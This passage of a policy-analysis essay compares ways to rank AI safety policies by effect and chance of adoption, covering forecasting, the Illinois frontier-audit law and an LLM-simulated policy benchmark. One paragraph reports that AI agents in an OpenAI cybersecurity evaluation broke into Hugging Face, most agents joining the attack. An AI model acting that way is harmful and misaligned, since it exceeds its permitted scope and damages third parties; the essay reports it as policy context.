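A forecaster gives a probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, for example that Congress will enact mandatory audits for frontier developers before 2029. Of the methods, forecasting is the closest to the definition of political feasibility and the only one that produces a record of past accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the law passes, someone who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and someone who gave it 70% scores 0.09. If it fails, they score 0.04 and 0.49. Averages over many questions show whose probabilities to trust.

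Predictions stated in words can't be tested this way. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that frontier safety legislation will gain "real momentum" in the new Congress and that gridlock is "a real possibility". Both could turn out right whether or not an audit law passes.

Even a good forecast already includes the lobbying and campaigning the forecaster expects, so it doesn't show how more of either would change a policy's chances, which a funder needs to know. To learn that, an analyst has to ask for two forecasts, one with the extra campaign and one without it. Only one of those conditions will happen, so nobody can check the predicted difference against a real outcome.

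### Illinois requires audits

Illinois offers a partial test of the American panel's judgment. RAND's experts put mandatory audits near the bottom of their list, and fifteen months later, on July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires them. The law applies most strictly to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that, from January 2028, these companies must hire independent auditors every year and publish summaries of the results. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

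The AI industry was divided over the bill, so it would have been a mistake to list it as a single opponent. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits, telling a committee that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification. Accredited auditors and a common standard might address much of that complaint, which an analyst would miss by recording only that TechNet was opposed.

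OpenAI and other large developers would have preferred a federal framework to a patchwork of state laws. With no federal law in sight, an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators in April that the company was open to a coordinated approach by several states. Congress's inaction may therefore have made the state law more feasible. If so, the chances of passing a federal law and the state law were not independent.

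The bill also gained sponsors once the outcome was clear. According to LegiScan, only one Republican senator had signed on as a sponsor before the Senate passed the bill, and seven more did so afterward. Those seven may well have voted for it, but counting sponsors at the end will overstate how much open support the bill had while the outcome was uncertain.

The Illinois law does not show that RAND's panel was simply wrong. The panel expected little from Congress, and the researchers looked to the states, where the law passed. The panel also rated a category of measures rather than a particular bill in one state, and a measure with poor prospects in most of the 50 states can still pass in one. A single success is also weak evidence against a low probability. If one forecaster had given Illinois a 10% chance of adopting audits by the end of 2026 and another had given it 50%, the law's passage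 would make the second forecaster's view five times as credible relative to the first as it was before, but events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten.

The audits in SB 315 are also milder than the term "mandatory audits" may have suggested to the panel. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could follow a poor framework, pass its audit and release a dangerous model. Illinois has shown that a legislature will accept an audit of compliance, but this is weaker evidence that one would accept an audit that could stop a release.

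Even with these allowances, the panel's ranking would have misled a funder who used it to decide which state bills to support. In early 2025, the funder might have dismissed mandatory audits as one of the least promising options, but one state legislature passed them almost unanimously the next year. The researchers' advice to look beyond Washington was sound, but their category ranking was less useful because it did not separate a measure's prospects in Congress from its prospects in state legislatures.

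The law may also have effects well beyond Illinois. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, though only about 20% of the population. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers deploy the same systems everywhere. But New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law, so Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an audit every year. If developers do comply across the country, an analyst estimating feasibility for one state should still count effects in all 50.

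### Congress after the incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 also tested how far a shock changes what politicians will accept. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On September 9, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

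Demands for federal action grew. At an event on the failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough and called for mandatory incident reporting. House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Yet Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. The incidents can't explain the vote in Illinois either, because both chambers had passed SB 315 in May.

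Later in September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord allowed for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. This fits the RAND panel's expectations well, because the federal government settled on a voluntary standard even after a serious incident and a developer's request for binding rules.

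Companies that have publicly promised outside audits may more readily accept a legal requirement, which would raise the chance of a federal law. They may also use the promise to argue that no law is necessary. We can't tell from the accord alone which effect will be stronger. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, and AP quotes its Nat Purser as saying that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A voluntary promise doesn't solve the main problem for her side, because a company under pressure can abandon it.

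By early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. The panel forecast that such a law was unlikely within five to ten years, a period that ends between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The November elections ended Republican control of Congress, which had been one obstacle, but the filibuster and the veto remain. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

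An estimate for the next few years also has to allow for future incidents. Suppose Policy A has a 10% chance of adoption in ordinary times and a 40% chance after a serious incident, and the chance of such an incident in the next three years is one in three. The overall chance of adoption is then ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%, the figure used in the original example. An analyst who assumed that politics would stay calm would estimate 10%, which is below the break-even probability of 16%, and would rank Policy B first.

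## Combining effect and feasibility in one ranking

An analyst who has estimated each policy's effect and chance of adoption still needs a way to turn those two numbers into one ranking. Four simple rules can produce a ranking, or at least narrow the list. They give different results when comparing Policy A, which would prevent 10 of every 100 serious incidents and has a 20% chance of adoption, with Policy B, which would prevent 2 and has an 80% chance.

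| Rule | Score | Policy A | Policy B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility threshold of 25% | Effect, if the chance is at least 25% | Removed | 2 | B first |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 × scaled effect + 0.5 × chance | 0.60 | 0.50 | A first |
| Expected value | Effect × chance | 2.0 | 1.6 | A first |
| Two separate scores | Effect and chance, side by side | 10 and 20% | 2 and 80% | Both stay, in no order |

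The 25% threshold and the equal weights are arbitrary, and other plausible values would reverse both of those results.

### A feasibility threshold

A feasibility threshold removes every policy whose chance of adoption is below a set minimum, then ranks the rest by effect. Under a 15% threshold, Policies A and B both stay and A ranks first, but a 25% threshold removes A and puts B first. The rule is quick to apply and leaves the effect estimates of the remaining policies unchanged. However, a 25% threshold excludes a policy with a 24% chance of adoption and ranks one with a 26% chance as if its adoption were certain. In the example of a federal audit law, three analysts with slightly different views of Congress estimated the chance of adoption at 10%, 18% and 29%, so only the most optimistic would keep the law under a 25% threshold.

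The loss can be large when a policy would do a lot of good. For example, a law that would prevent 60 of every 100 incidents and has a 10% chance of adoption has an expected value of 6. That is three times the expected value of Policy A, but a 25% threshold would still remove the law.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict threshold as one part of the larger method by Diakopoulos and co-authors mentioned earlier. The four researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves and excluded any measure that received even one rating of "nonviable", for legal or technical reasons. This left 22 of 31 measures against political manipulation. One of the excluded measures was government legal action against news organizations that spread fake news, which conflicts with freedom of the press.

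A one-vote veto guards against impossible proposals but makes mistaken exclusions more likely. If each of four experts wrongly rejects a workable measure 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the panel will reject it about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum puts effect and feasibility on a common scale and adds them:

score = w × scaled effect + (1 − w) × chance of adoption,

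where w is the weight on effect, between 0 and 1. Dividing each effect by the largest one, 10, gives A a scaled effect of 1 and B a scaled effect of 0.2. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and B scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. B moves ahead if w is below about 43%.

The approach is common in health care, where agencies must decide which treatments to fund. Models of this general type, which give each option a value on several criteria, are the most widely used in health decisions, according to *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*. Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) report in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?* that supporters claim explicit weights make the values behind a decision more consistent and transparent.

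The weights also determine how much feasibility makes up for a lack of effect, so a policy with no effect can rank first if it is likely enough to be adopted. Suppose Policy E is a public pledge that would prevent no incidents and has a 95% chance of adoption. With a weight of 0.4 on effect, E ranks first with a score of 0.57, ahead of B at 0.56 and A at 0.52.

Morton (2016), in *Treacle and smallpox*, proposes two tests that would catch this kind of error in health models. A model fails the treacle test if a completely ineffective treatment could rank first, and it fails the smallpox test if the top-ranked treatment could be for a disease that nobody has. According to the paper, the models in some published studies would fail such tests. An analyst can fix a model that fails the treacle test by requiring a minimum effect before adding up scores.

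The result can also depend on which other policies are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes Policy F, which would prevent 50 incidents but has almost no chance of adoption. The largest effect is now 50, so A's scaled effect falls from 1 to 0.2 and B's from 0.2 to 0.04. With equal weights, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.42, so B overtakes A even though neither policy has changed. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by counting 100 prevented incidents as 1, but then has to defend that scale as well as the weights.

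Some good policies cannot rank first under any weights. Policy G would prevent 5 incidents and has a 45% chance of adoption, so its expected value is 2.25, higher than A's or B's. On the original scale, its weighted score is between 0.45 and 0.50 whatever the weights, while either A or B always scores at least 0.54. A weighted sum can rank policies that are very good on one measure above those that are moderately good on both. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which also adds weighted scores, may miss trade-offs of this kind.

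### Expected value and the break-even probability

Multiplying effect by the chance of adoption avoids the problem with Policy E, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. It also needs no weights. A's break-even probability comes from setting its expected value equal to B's:

10 × p = 2 × 0.80, so p = 1.6 ÷ 10 = 16%.

A policy's break-even probability is its rival's chance multiplied by the rival's effect and divided by the policy's own effect. A's effect is five times as large as B's, so A breaks even at a fifth of B's chance. This is useful when nobody trusts an exact forecast. An analyst who can't choose between 20% and 30% for A can still rank A above B, because both figures exceed the break-even probability.

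However, the break-even probability is only as reliable as the effect estimates used to calculate it. After shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a typical value, A's effect is 6.5 and B's is 2.1. With the same 20% forecast, A now ranks behind B, with an expected value of 1.3 against about 1.7, and A's break-even probability rises to 26%.

Multiplication also compounds the uncertainty. A's effect had a range of 1 to 19, and analysts could reasonably put its chance anywhere from 10% to 29%. The expected value is 0.1 with both low figures and 5.5 with both high ones. These extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the range between them is wide enough that analysts can conclude little from a figure like 2.0 alone.

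The rule assumes that a 20% chance of preventing 10 incidents is worth as much as preventing 2 for certain. A minister who needs some progress before an election may prefer the surer policy, while one who fears a catastrophe that only the stronger law would stop may prefer to try for that law. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt has no effect, good or bad, beyond the effort already counted. The chance and the effect must also be for the same version of the bill. If A has a 20% chance only because legislators expect to weaken it, multiplying that chance by the effect of the full version overstates A's value.

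Publishing only the product also invites double discounting.

### Two scores, without the dominated policies

An analyst can remove only the dominated policies instead of combining the numbers. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both effect and feasibility and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both stay and the reader chooses. This method doesn't require weighting effect against feasibility.

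It also leaves more work for the reader, because many policies may survive when there are dozens to begin with. Health agencies face a similar problem when committees discuss each treatment from a sheet that lists its performance on every criterion. *Health Benefit Package Revision Is an Art as Much as a Science* notes that the sheet encourages committees to consider all the criteria, but strong voices can dominate the discussion. Judging many treatments this way can also tire members and lead to worse decisions.

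Removing dominated policies can also leave useless ones on the list. Policy E, the pledge, would prevent no incidents, but no policy dominates it because its 95% chance of adoption is the highest on the list. A small error can also remove a good policy. Policy C was estimated to prevent 8 incidents and Policy A 10. If C had a 15% chance of adoption, A would dominate it, because A's chance is 20%. But after shrinkage, C's effect was 7.1 and A's was 6.5, so C would no longer be dominated. An analyst should therefore remove a policy only when the differences are larger than the likely errors.

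Dominance also matters only if the policies compete. If a government can adopt both A and C, C may be the next best policy after A, so being dominated by A is no reason to delete it.

Barnett and colleagues considered searching for the undominated options but chose explicit weights. They argue that weights force people to state their priorities before they see which policies rank highest, which makes the choice more accountable than picking a favorite from a list afterward. This is an advantage if the weights are fixed in advance. But an analyst who can rerun the calculation with new weights until a favored policy ranks first is no more accountable than a reader choosing from separate columns for effect and feasibility.

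### What a campaign would change

None of these rules tells a campaigner where to spend money, because none measures what a campaign would change. The value of a campaign is

effect × (chance with the campaign − chance without it).

Suppose the same budget would raise A's chance from 20% to 21% or B's from 80% to 90%. The money would prevent 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 incidents in expectation if spent on A and 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 if spent on B, so B is the better use of it.

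Because A's effect is five times as large as B's, spending the budget on A would break even with a ten-point gain for B if it raised A's chance by two percentage points. This comparison doesn't depend on either policy's starting chance, so a campaigner could be quite wrong about whether A stands at 10% or 30% and still choose correctly, provided the estimate of the change is about right.

The starting chance does limit how much a campaign can achieve. B can gain at most 20 points, worth 0.4 incidents, while A could in principle gain 80 points, worth 8. If campaigners removed A's main obstacle, such as a single committee chair who refuses to schedule a vote, A could become the better choice. Campaigners should therefore ask what is blocking each policy, rather than assume that a low chance is hard to raise or a high one easy.

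Costs can differ too. If the ten points for B cost three times as much as the one point for A, B's gain per unit of money is about 0.07 and A's is 0.1, so A is the better use of money. The return also usually changes as spending grows. The first grant to a neglected bill may pay for a competent draft and the search for a sponsor, while the tenth may pay for advertisements that few people notice.

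Estimates of these changes are hard to check, but if an analyst reports only the current chance, the funder has to guess the changes, probably with less information than the analyst has.

### Rival policies and compatible ones

A ranking also needs to make clear whether choosing one policy means giving up another. If a legislature can pass both A and B and their effects add up, their combined expected value is 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6. The only choice left is where to spend limited effort, and a funder can support policies in order of gain per dollar until the money runs out.

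However, the effects of policies often overlap. Suppose the 2 incidents that B would prevent are among the 10 that A would prevent. B then helps only if A fails to pass. If the two votes are independent, B adds 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, and the total is 3.28. A third policy might overlap with both, so the best pair of policies need not be the two that rank highest separately.

If the legislature will take up only one AI bill this session, A ranks above B, 2.0 to 1.6. But if A's sponsors could turn to B after A failed, and B then had a 50% chance of passing, starting with A would be worth 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.8. If A failed too late in the session to try B, the figure would stay at 2.0. A table that gives one probability per policy doesn't show this difference.

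### A simulated ranking of AI policies

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies the expected-value rule to actual types of AI policy, using language models to estimate the chance of adoption. The ranking is in an appendix to the September 2026 preprint and comes from a precursor to the system that the preprint introduces. The researchers say a newer benchmark supersedes their test of the adoption model, and they report the older test "as provenance, not as a current claim". The work is still a useful example because it follows the method from simulating politics to ranking policies.

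In the simulation, language-model agents play stakeholders such as a politician, a voter, an AI company, a national security agency and a research lab. Each agent tries to maximize a weighted sum of re-election, party success, the economy, national security and AI safety, in which safety usually isn't the largest term. Each agent also reports its stance on the proposed measure, from −2 to +2, and how much AI matters to it at the time. Another agent, playing the government, weighs the stakeholders by electoral power and estimates the probability that the measure will be adopted.

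Le and colleagues tested the model on 48 real decisions about AI from 2023 to 2025, described neutrally so that the wording would not reveal the outcome. It predicted 37 correctly (77%), with a Brier score of 0.11. Accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear (consistent with 18 of 19) and 66% on hard cases (consistent with 19 of 29). Across three neutral wordings of the cases, accuracy ranged from 73% to 81%, and only four of the 48 predictions changed.

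The scoring was generous when a measure had passed only in part or was still pending. Any forecast between 25% and 75% counted as correct in those cases, so someone who answered 50% every time would have got them all right.

The 77% is also hard to judge without a simpler method to compare it with. The newer benchmark in the same preprint, which uses different bills, includes such a comparison. Predictions based only on a bill's jurisdiction had a balanced accuracy of 86%, which is the average of the accuracy on measures that passed and the accuracy on measures that failed. A language model given information about the bill scored 80%, and 89% when it was also given a list of events leading up to the bill. Much of these models' accuracy may therefore come from where and when a bill appears rather than from what it would do.

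A language model may also recall real outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them. To test for this, Le and colleagues invented eight cases in fictional places, and the model predicted the intended outcome in all eight. They also reversed the incentives in five real cases, and the prediction reversed each time. For example, the predicted chance of passing an election-deepfake ban, which had passed in reality, fell to 30% when the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was costly. These results are evidence that the model responds to incentives and does not just recall outcomes. But the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, so the tests can't show that real legislatures respond to incentives in the same way.

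The model's errors in the main test were concentrated in surprising cases, including places that were the first to adopt a type of law. Illinois's audit law is a similar case. A funder looking for strong laws with underrated prospects would need the model to be accurate in these surprising cases.

The researchers ranked the measures by multiplying each one's chance of adoption by an effectiveness score of 0.8 for high, 0.5 for medium or 0.2 for low.

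| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of election deepfakes | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| License for frontier training | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

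The license comes near the bottom because the simulated government almost never adopts it. But the effectiveness score measures only whether a policy supplies the control needed to stop a certain kind of failure, not how bad that failure would be. The license and the deepfake rule both get 0.8, although one is meant to prevent disasters caused by the most capable models and the other to stop fake videos from deceiving voters. Their effect sizes, as defined here, could be very different.

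Multiplying each product by the size of the harm would correct this. The deepfake rule's chance is nine times the license's (0.72 ÷ 0.08), and the two are equally effective, so the license would rank higher if the harm it addresses is more than nine times as large. To rank above the robocall ban, it would have to address a harm a little over ten times as large. "Size" here has to include how likely the harm is, since a terrible event that will almost certainly never happen may be a smaller problem than a common fraud. Still, the Delphi study's severity scale runs from harms that kill fewer than 100 people to harms that kill more than a million, so a ratio of nine is not hard to reach. Because the ranking leaves out the size of the harm, a measure against a harm that never occurs could come first, so the ranking also fails Morton's smallpox test.

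Another problem is that the lowest value on the three-value effectiveness scale is 0.2, so a completely useless policy would still score 0.2 times its chance of adoption. Multiplying the two protects against useless policies only if effectiveness can be zero. The researchers describe voluntary commitments as toothless, yet these score 0.17, almost three times as much as the license.

#### The license after an attack

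The license's low rank also depends on the political situation. Le and colleagues reran the simulation for the period after an attack on a power grid, and the license's chance of adoption rose from 0.08 to 0.82. Its product becomes 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.66, level with the robocall ban and ahead of the deepfake rule if the other measures' chances stay the same. The license's chance was 0.72 when voters blamed AI for high unemployment, 0.18 before an election, and still 0.08 in a shrinking economy that depended on AI for growth. In that economy, a lighter rule requiring developers only to report large training runs had a 0.72 chance.

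If the chance of an attack is one in three, as in the earlier estimate for Policy A, the license's overall chance of adoption is ⅔ × 0.08 + ⅓ × 0.82, or about 0.33. To lead the ranking, the license would then need to address a harm only about 2.2 times as large as the harm from election deepfakes, instead of nine times.

The researchers say that the order of the measures and the shift between situations are more informative than the exact values. That advice is sound, because each of the ten probabilities they report for the two measures across five situations is one of five numbers: 0.08, 0.18, 0.62, 0.72 and 0.82. The language model may be defaulting to a few values instead of making fine distinctions. Even the size of the shift is uncertain. The Hugging Face attack did not lead Congress to pass a comprehensive law within months, though it was probably a milder shock than an attack on a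 power grid.

#### Phasing the license in

Le and colleagues also used the system to look for a version of the license that could pass. A sample policy brief gives the immediate license a 4% chance of passing and names opposition from the AI industry as the main obstacle. The best change the system found was to phase in the license over three years and add support for workers who have to change jobs, which raised the score from 0.03 to 0.19. According to the brief, the phased version is politically feasible and keeps most of the risk reduction.

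The brief does not give the phased license's chance of adoption. If the score is the chance multiplied by effectiveness, as 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.03 suggests, that chance would be about 24% with effectiveness still at 0.8, or about 32% if phasing in reduced effectiveness to 0.6. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the same appendix elsewhere gives the immediate license a chance of 8%, not 4%, and from 8% the score would rise about threefold. The chance for voluntary commitments also differs, from 60% in the brief to 85% in the ranking.

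Even a threefold gain would be valuable if the two versions were almost equally effective, which depends on what happens during the three years. If the most dangerous models arrive in the first two years, a license that is not yet fully in force will be much less effective than the word "most" implies.

#### How stable the rankings are

To test whether their rankings depended on exact inputs, the researchers added random noise to the hand-coded scores for 15 policy goals, each with three candidate measures. The top choice stayed the same in 98.5% of trials with noise of up to 0.10 in either direction, and in 89.1% with noise of up to 0.20. The top choice was fragile for two of the goals because their leading measures had nearly equal scores. The researchers also replaced multiplication with other rules. Using only each measure's weakest score gave the same winner for all 15 goals, while adding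 the scores gave a different winner for three.

The noise test shows that small coding errors rarely matter. It can't detect a missing factor, such as the size of the harm, and a ninefold difference in harm is far larger than any noise the researchers added.

The researchers also compared the system's choices with those of five simulated experts, each with a single concern such as security or law. The system's choice matched the experts' most popular one in 14 of the 15 sets. Because language models played the experts too, the researchers claim only that the system is consistent with other language models, and say that nobody has yet compared it with human judgment. They also advise that the system's users should set its weights, which seems right because the weights determine how much popularity can offset risk.

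### How weights change the preferred policies

Barnett and colleagues show how much a ranking can change when only the weights differ. They studied three harms from the use of generative AI in the news: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against these harms in earlier research, for example that publishers should disclose any use of AI in their stories. The researchers looked for the best combination of measures for each harm, so their method assumes by default that policies are compatible.

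Each combination gets a score of

α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support,

where α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1. To estimate harm reduction, a language model takes short stories about the harm, set in 2029, and rewrites them as if legislators had enacted the measures. A model then rates the old and new versions for severity and for how many people the harm affects. The researchers tuned this rating model against human judgments, and its severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings on a test set. They assessed cost themselves, and took public support from earlier participants, who had rated how far they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it should be.

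With 31 possible measures against political manipulation, there are more than two billion combinations. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random combinations, mixes the ones that score best, makes occasional random changes, and repeats. The table shows the average results across the three harms.

| Weights on harm reduction, cost and public support | Measures chosen | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
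|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |

When only harm reduction counted, the method recommended 11 measures on average. With equal weights, it usually recommended one. For political manipulation, the equal-weight recommendation was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. The same method could therefore lead a government to adopt a single transparency rule or a long program of legislation, depending on the weights it chose.

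Three measures achieved 95% of the fall in severity that 11 did. This might mean that a few measures produce most of the benefit, or that the language model writes a milder story whenever the prompt mentions new laws, largely regardless of how many. Barnett and colleagues say that their scores represent perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and that policymakers would need to evaluate the chosen measures by other means.

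Some of the preference for short lists comes from the formula itself, which adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public support. Each new measure therefore raises the total cost, and it also lowers the support score if it is less popular than the average so far. Another equally reasonable formula using the same weights might produce a longer list.

The search adds some randomness too. Each harm had 14 runs across seven sets of weights, or about two runs per set. Two-thirds of the recommended combinations were unique, and repeated runs with the same weights often gave different combinations with similar scores. The researchers present this variety as a starting point for discussion, but it also means that differences between two recommendations may not all come from their weights. More runs would help, though each took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

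When the researchers removed harm reduction from the formula, the method selected a single low-cost, popular measure for each harm. For unemployment, that measure was for news publishers to employ people to check facts produced by AI. When they removed cost, the experts' exclusions no longer applied, and in 67% of the runs the recommendations included at least one measure that an expert had called nonviable. They conclude that expert assessment is essential, and they recommend excluding nonviable measures from the start instead of treating infeasibility as a very high cost.

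The scores for cost and public support are also rough measures of political feasibility. The cost score combines legal, political and technical difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge, and the public support score came from online participants who did not represent any particular electorate.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest a procedure that needs no weights on cost or popularity. Experts would first rule out nonviable measures, and a search would then select only for the greatest harm reduction. A panel would estimate the costs of the selected measures, and the public would vote on them. Cost and popularity would therefore enter only in the last two steps, after the effects had been scored. But the experts may rule out some measures for political reasons, as well as legal and technical ones, before anyone has estimated their effects.

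## Reasons to adjust the ranking for politics

An analyst can apply any of these rules and still doubt whether a ranking should account for politics. Supporters and opponents of an adjustment agree that a policy must be adopted to prevent harm, but opponents would rank policies by effect alone and let readers allow for the chance of adoption. Supporters also argue that waiting for the best policy may do harm, that one policy's effect may depend on another that can't pass, that a reform may strengthen groups that later block further reform, and that advocates may lose credibility by making ambitious demands.

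### What waiting costs

Analysts usually compare policies as if they would all start on the same date. Goulder (2020), in *Timing Is Everything*, criticizes this habit in climate economics because it favors policies that look cheap but would take years to pass. A more expensive policy that is much more likely to pass soon can have a lower expected cost once the analyst counts the damage from emissions during the delay.

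Delaying action on climate change is harmful for physical reasons. Even if all human emissions of carbon dioxide stopped, its concentration would take one to three centuries to return to preindustrial levels. Some damage, such as the loss of species, is irreversible. Dangerous levels of warming are also close. At 2018 emission rates, the world had an even chance of reaching 1.5°C of warming within 10 to 20 years.

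Legal Planet's *In Climate Policy, A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2013) quotes estimates from a study in *Nature* of how delay affects climate policy. For a 60% chance of success, governments would need a carbon price of about $60 a ton if they began in 2015, but about $150 if they began in 2020. Waiting until 2025 would cut the chance to 34%, and the researchers found no feasible rise in the price or improvement in technology that could make up for the delay.

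Goulder applies the argument to different designs for an American carbon tax. In most economic analyses, the best use of the revenue is to cut income taxes across the board, but voters would hardly notice the benefit, so the plan has little political support. Paying an equal rebate to every household is less efficient by the usual measure but may be easier to pass. Tax credits for the industries that would lose most could reduce their opposition. Such additions may be worth the cost if they bring the tax into force sooner, although economists often consider them a waste of money. Goulder says only that these versions could rank higher, and does not calculate a new ranking.

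Suppose that 100 serious AI incidents would occur over the next ten years, spread evenly, and that the legislature can pass either Policy A or Policy B but not both. B would prevent 2 incidents if it started today. A would prevent 10% of the incidents still to come when it starts, which is 5 if it starts in five years and 2 if it starts in eight. Waiting for A therefore prevents more incidents than passing B today if the wait is less than eight years. If 80 of the 100 incidents would happen in the first three years, the wait would have to be less than three years.

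The main objection is that waiting can bring benefits. Goulder acknowledges in a footnote that delay leaves time to find cheaper ways to reduce emissions. He can't put a figure on this benefit, but thinks it reasonable to assume that it offsets only part of the cost of delay. That assumption is harder to defend for AI, because nobody knows when the worst incidents would come and methods for testing models are changing quickly. An audit law that specifies today's tests may require ones that models have already learned to recognize. The legislature could instead leave the choice of tests to a regulator, which would reduce the benefit of waiting. Some AI decisions are also irreversible. For example, a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't recall the copies.

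Goulder would leave forecasts of adoption to political scientists and politicians. He wants economists to show which adoption dates a reader would have to assume for one policy to beat another. The eight-year limit above is a result of this kind. A legislator can use it to see how long A is worth waiting for, without relying on the analyst's opinion of the legislature.

### When one rule depends on another

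If a policy can't pass, the next one on a list ranked only by effect may not be the best alternative. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) explain why in *The General Theory of Second Best*. They considered an economy that reaches its best outcome only if several conditions hold at once. If one of those conditions can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer desirable, even where that is still possible.

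Suppose a repair rule requires developers to fix serious flaws within 30 days of an audit, and a publication rule requires auditors to publish the details of every flaw on day 31. Outside experts can use the published details to check the repairs if both rules are in force, but with only the publication rule, attackers can use those details to exploit unfixed flaws.

| Rules in force | Incidents prevented per 100 |
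|---|---|
| Repair and publication | 20 |
| Repair only | 8 |
| Publication only | −4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Legal protection for employees who report dangers would prevent another 3 incidents, whichever of the other rules are in force. An analyst could rank the three rules by how many fewer incidents the full package would prevent without each one. The repair rule comes first at 24 (the difference between 20 and −4), publication second at 12, and employee protection third at 3.

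If the legislature refuses to pass the repair rule, employee protection should come first, even though publication is next on the list. Publication alone would cause 4 more incidents per 100, so the legislature should not pass that rule.

Multiplying each effect by the chance of adoption doesn't solve the problem. If the two remaining rules each have a 50% chance, their expected values are 6 and 1.5, which is still the wrong order, because the figure of 12 for publication assumes that the repair rule is in force. If the repair rule has a chance p of passing, the expected effect of publication is

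12p − 4(1 − p) = 16p − 4.

Publication therefore helps on average only if the repair rule has more than a 25% chance of passing, and it beats employee protection only if that chance is above about 44%. An analyst who estimated each rule's effect as if it were the only new law would see that publication could do harm, but would undervalue it if the repair rule then passed.

This argument doesn't apply where policies don't interact. Employee protection is worth 3 in every case, so an analyst can rank it without knowing what else will pass. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also suggests that the best achievable state may still be the one closest to the ideal, provided that we describe states by features that are valuable in themselves and that more of each feature is always better. Fewer deaths from AI would be such a feature, whereas a publication rule is valuable only for what it prevents.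 It therefore makes sense to get as close as possible to the ideal level of safety, even if that means passing laws that are further from the ideal list.

Another objection comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues that policymakers should keep to the ideal rules when they have no idea how a missing condition affects the others. For example, suppose audits every 12 months would be best in an ideal system, but a missing rule has changed the best interval to either 8 or 16 months, with equal odds. If the loss equals the square of the error in months, keeping the 12-month interval gives a loss of 4² = 16. Changing to 8 months gives no loss if that is right and a loss of 8² = 64 if it is wrong, for an average of 32, so staying at 12 months is better.

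Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, replies that Ng's proof applies only if the system was ideal to begin with, and real policymakers don't start there. If they know as little as Ng supposes, then by the same reasoning they should leave things as they are, and a country with no audits would have no reason to introduce yearly ones. Lipsey still thinks governments can act before they have worked out the best possible package. He and Lancaster meant their theorem as a warning against applying ideal rules one at a time, and he agrees with Ng that a government should tax heavy polluters even if it doesn't understand every side effect.

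An analyst can usually heed the warning without much work. If one of the 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues turns out to be politically impossible, the analyst has to check only the other 26, and can quickly set aside those that clearly don't depend on it. Studying all 351 pairs of measures would be far too much work.

### Reforms that strengthen later opponents

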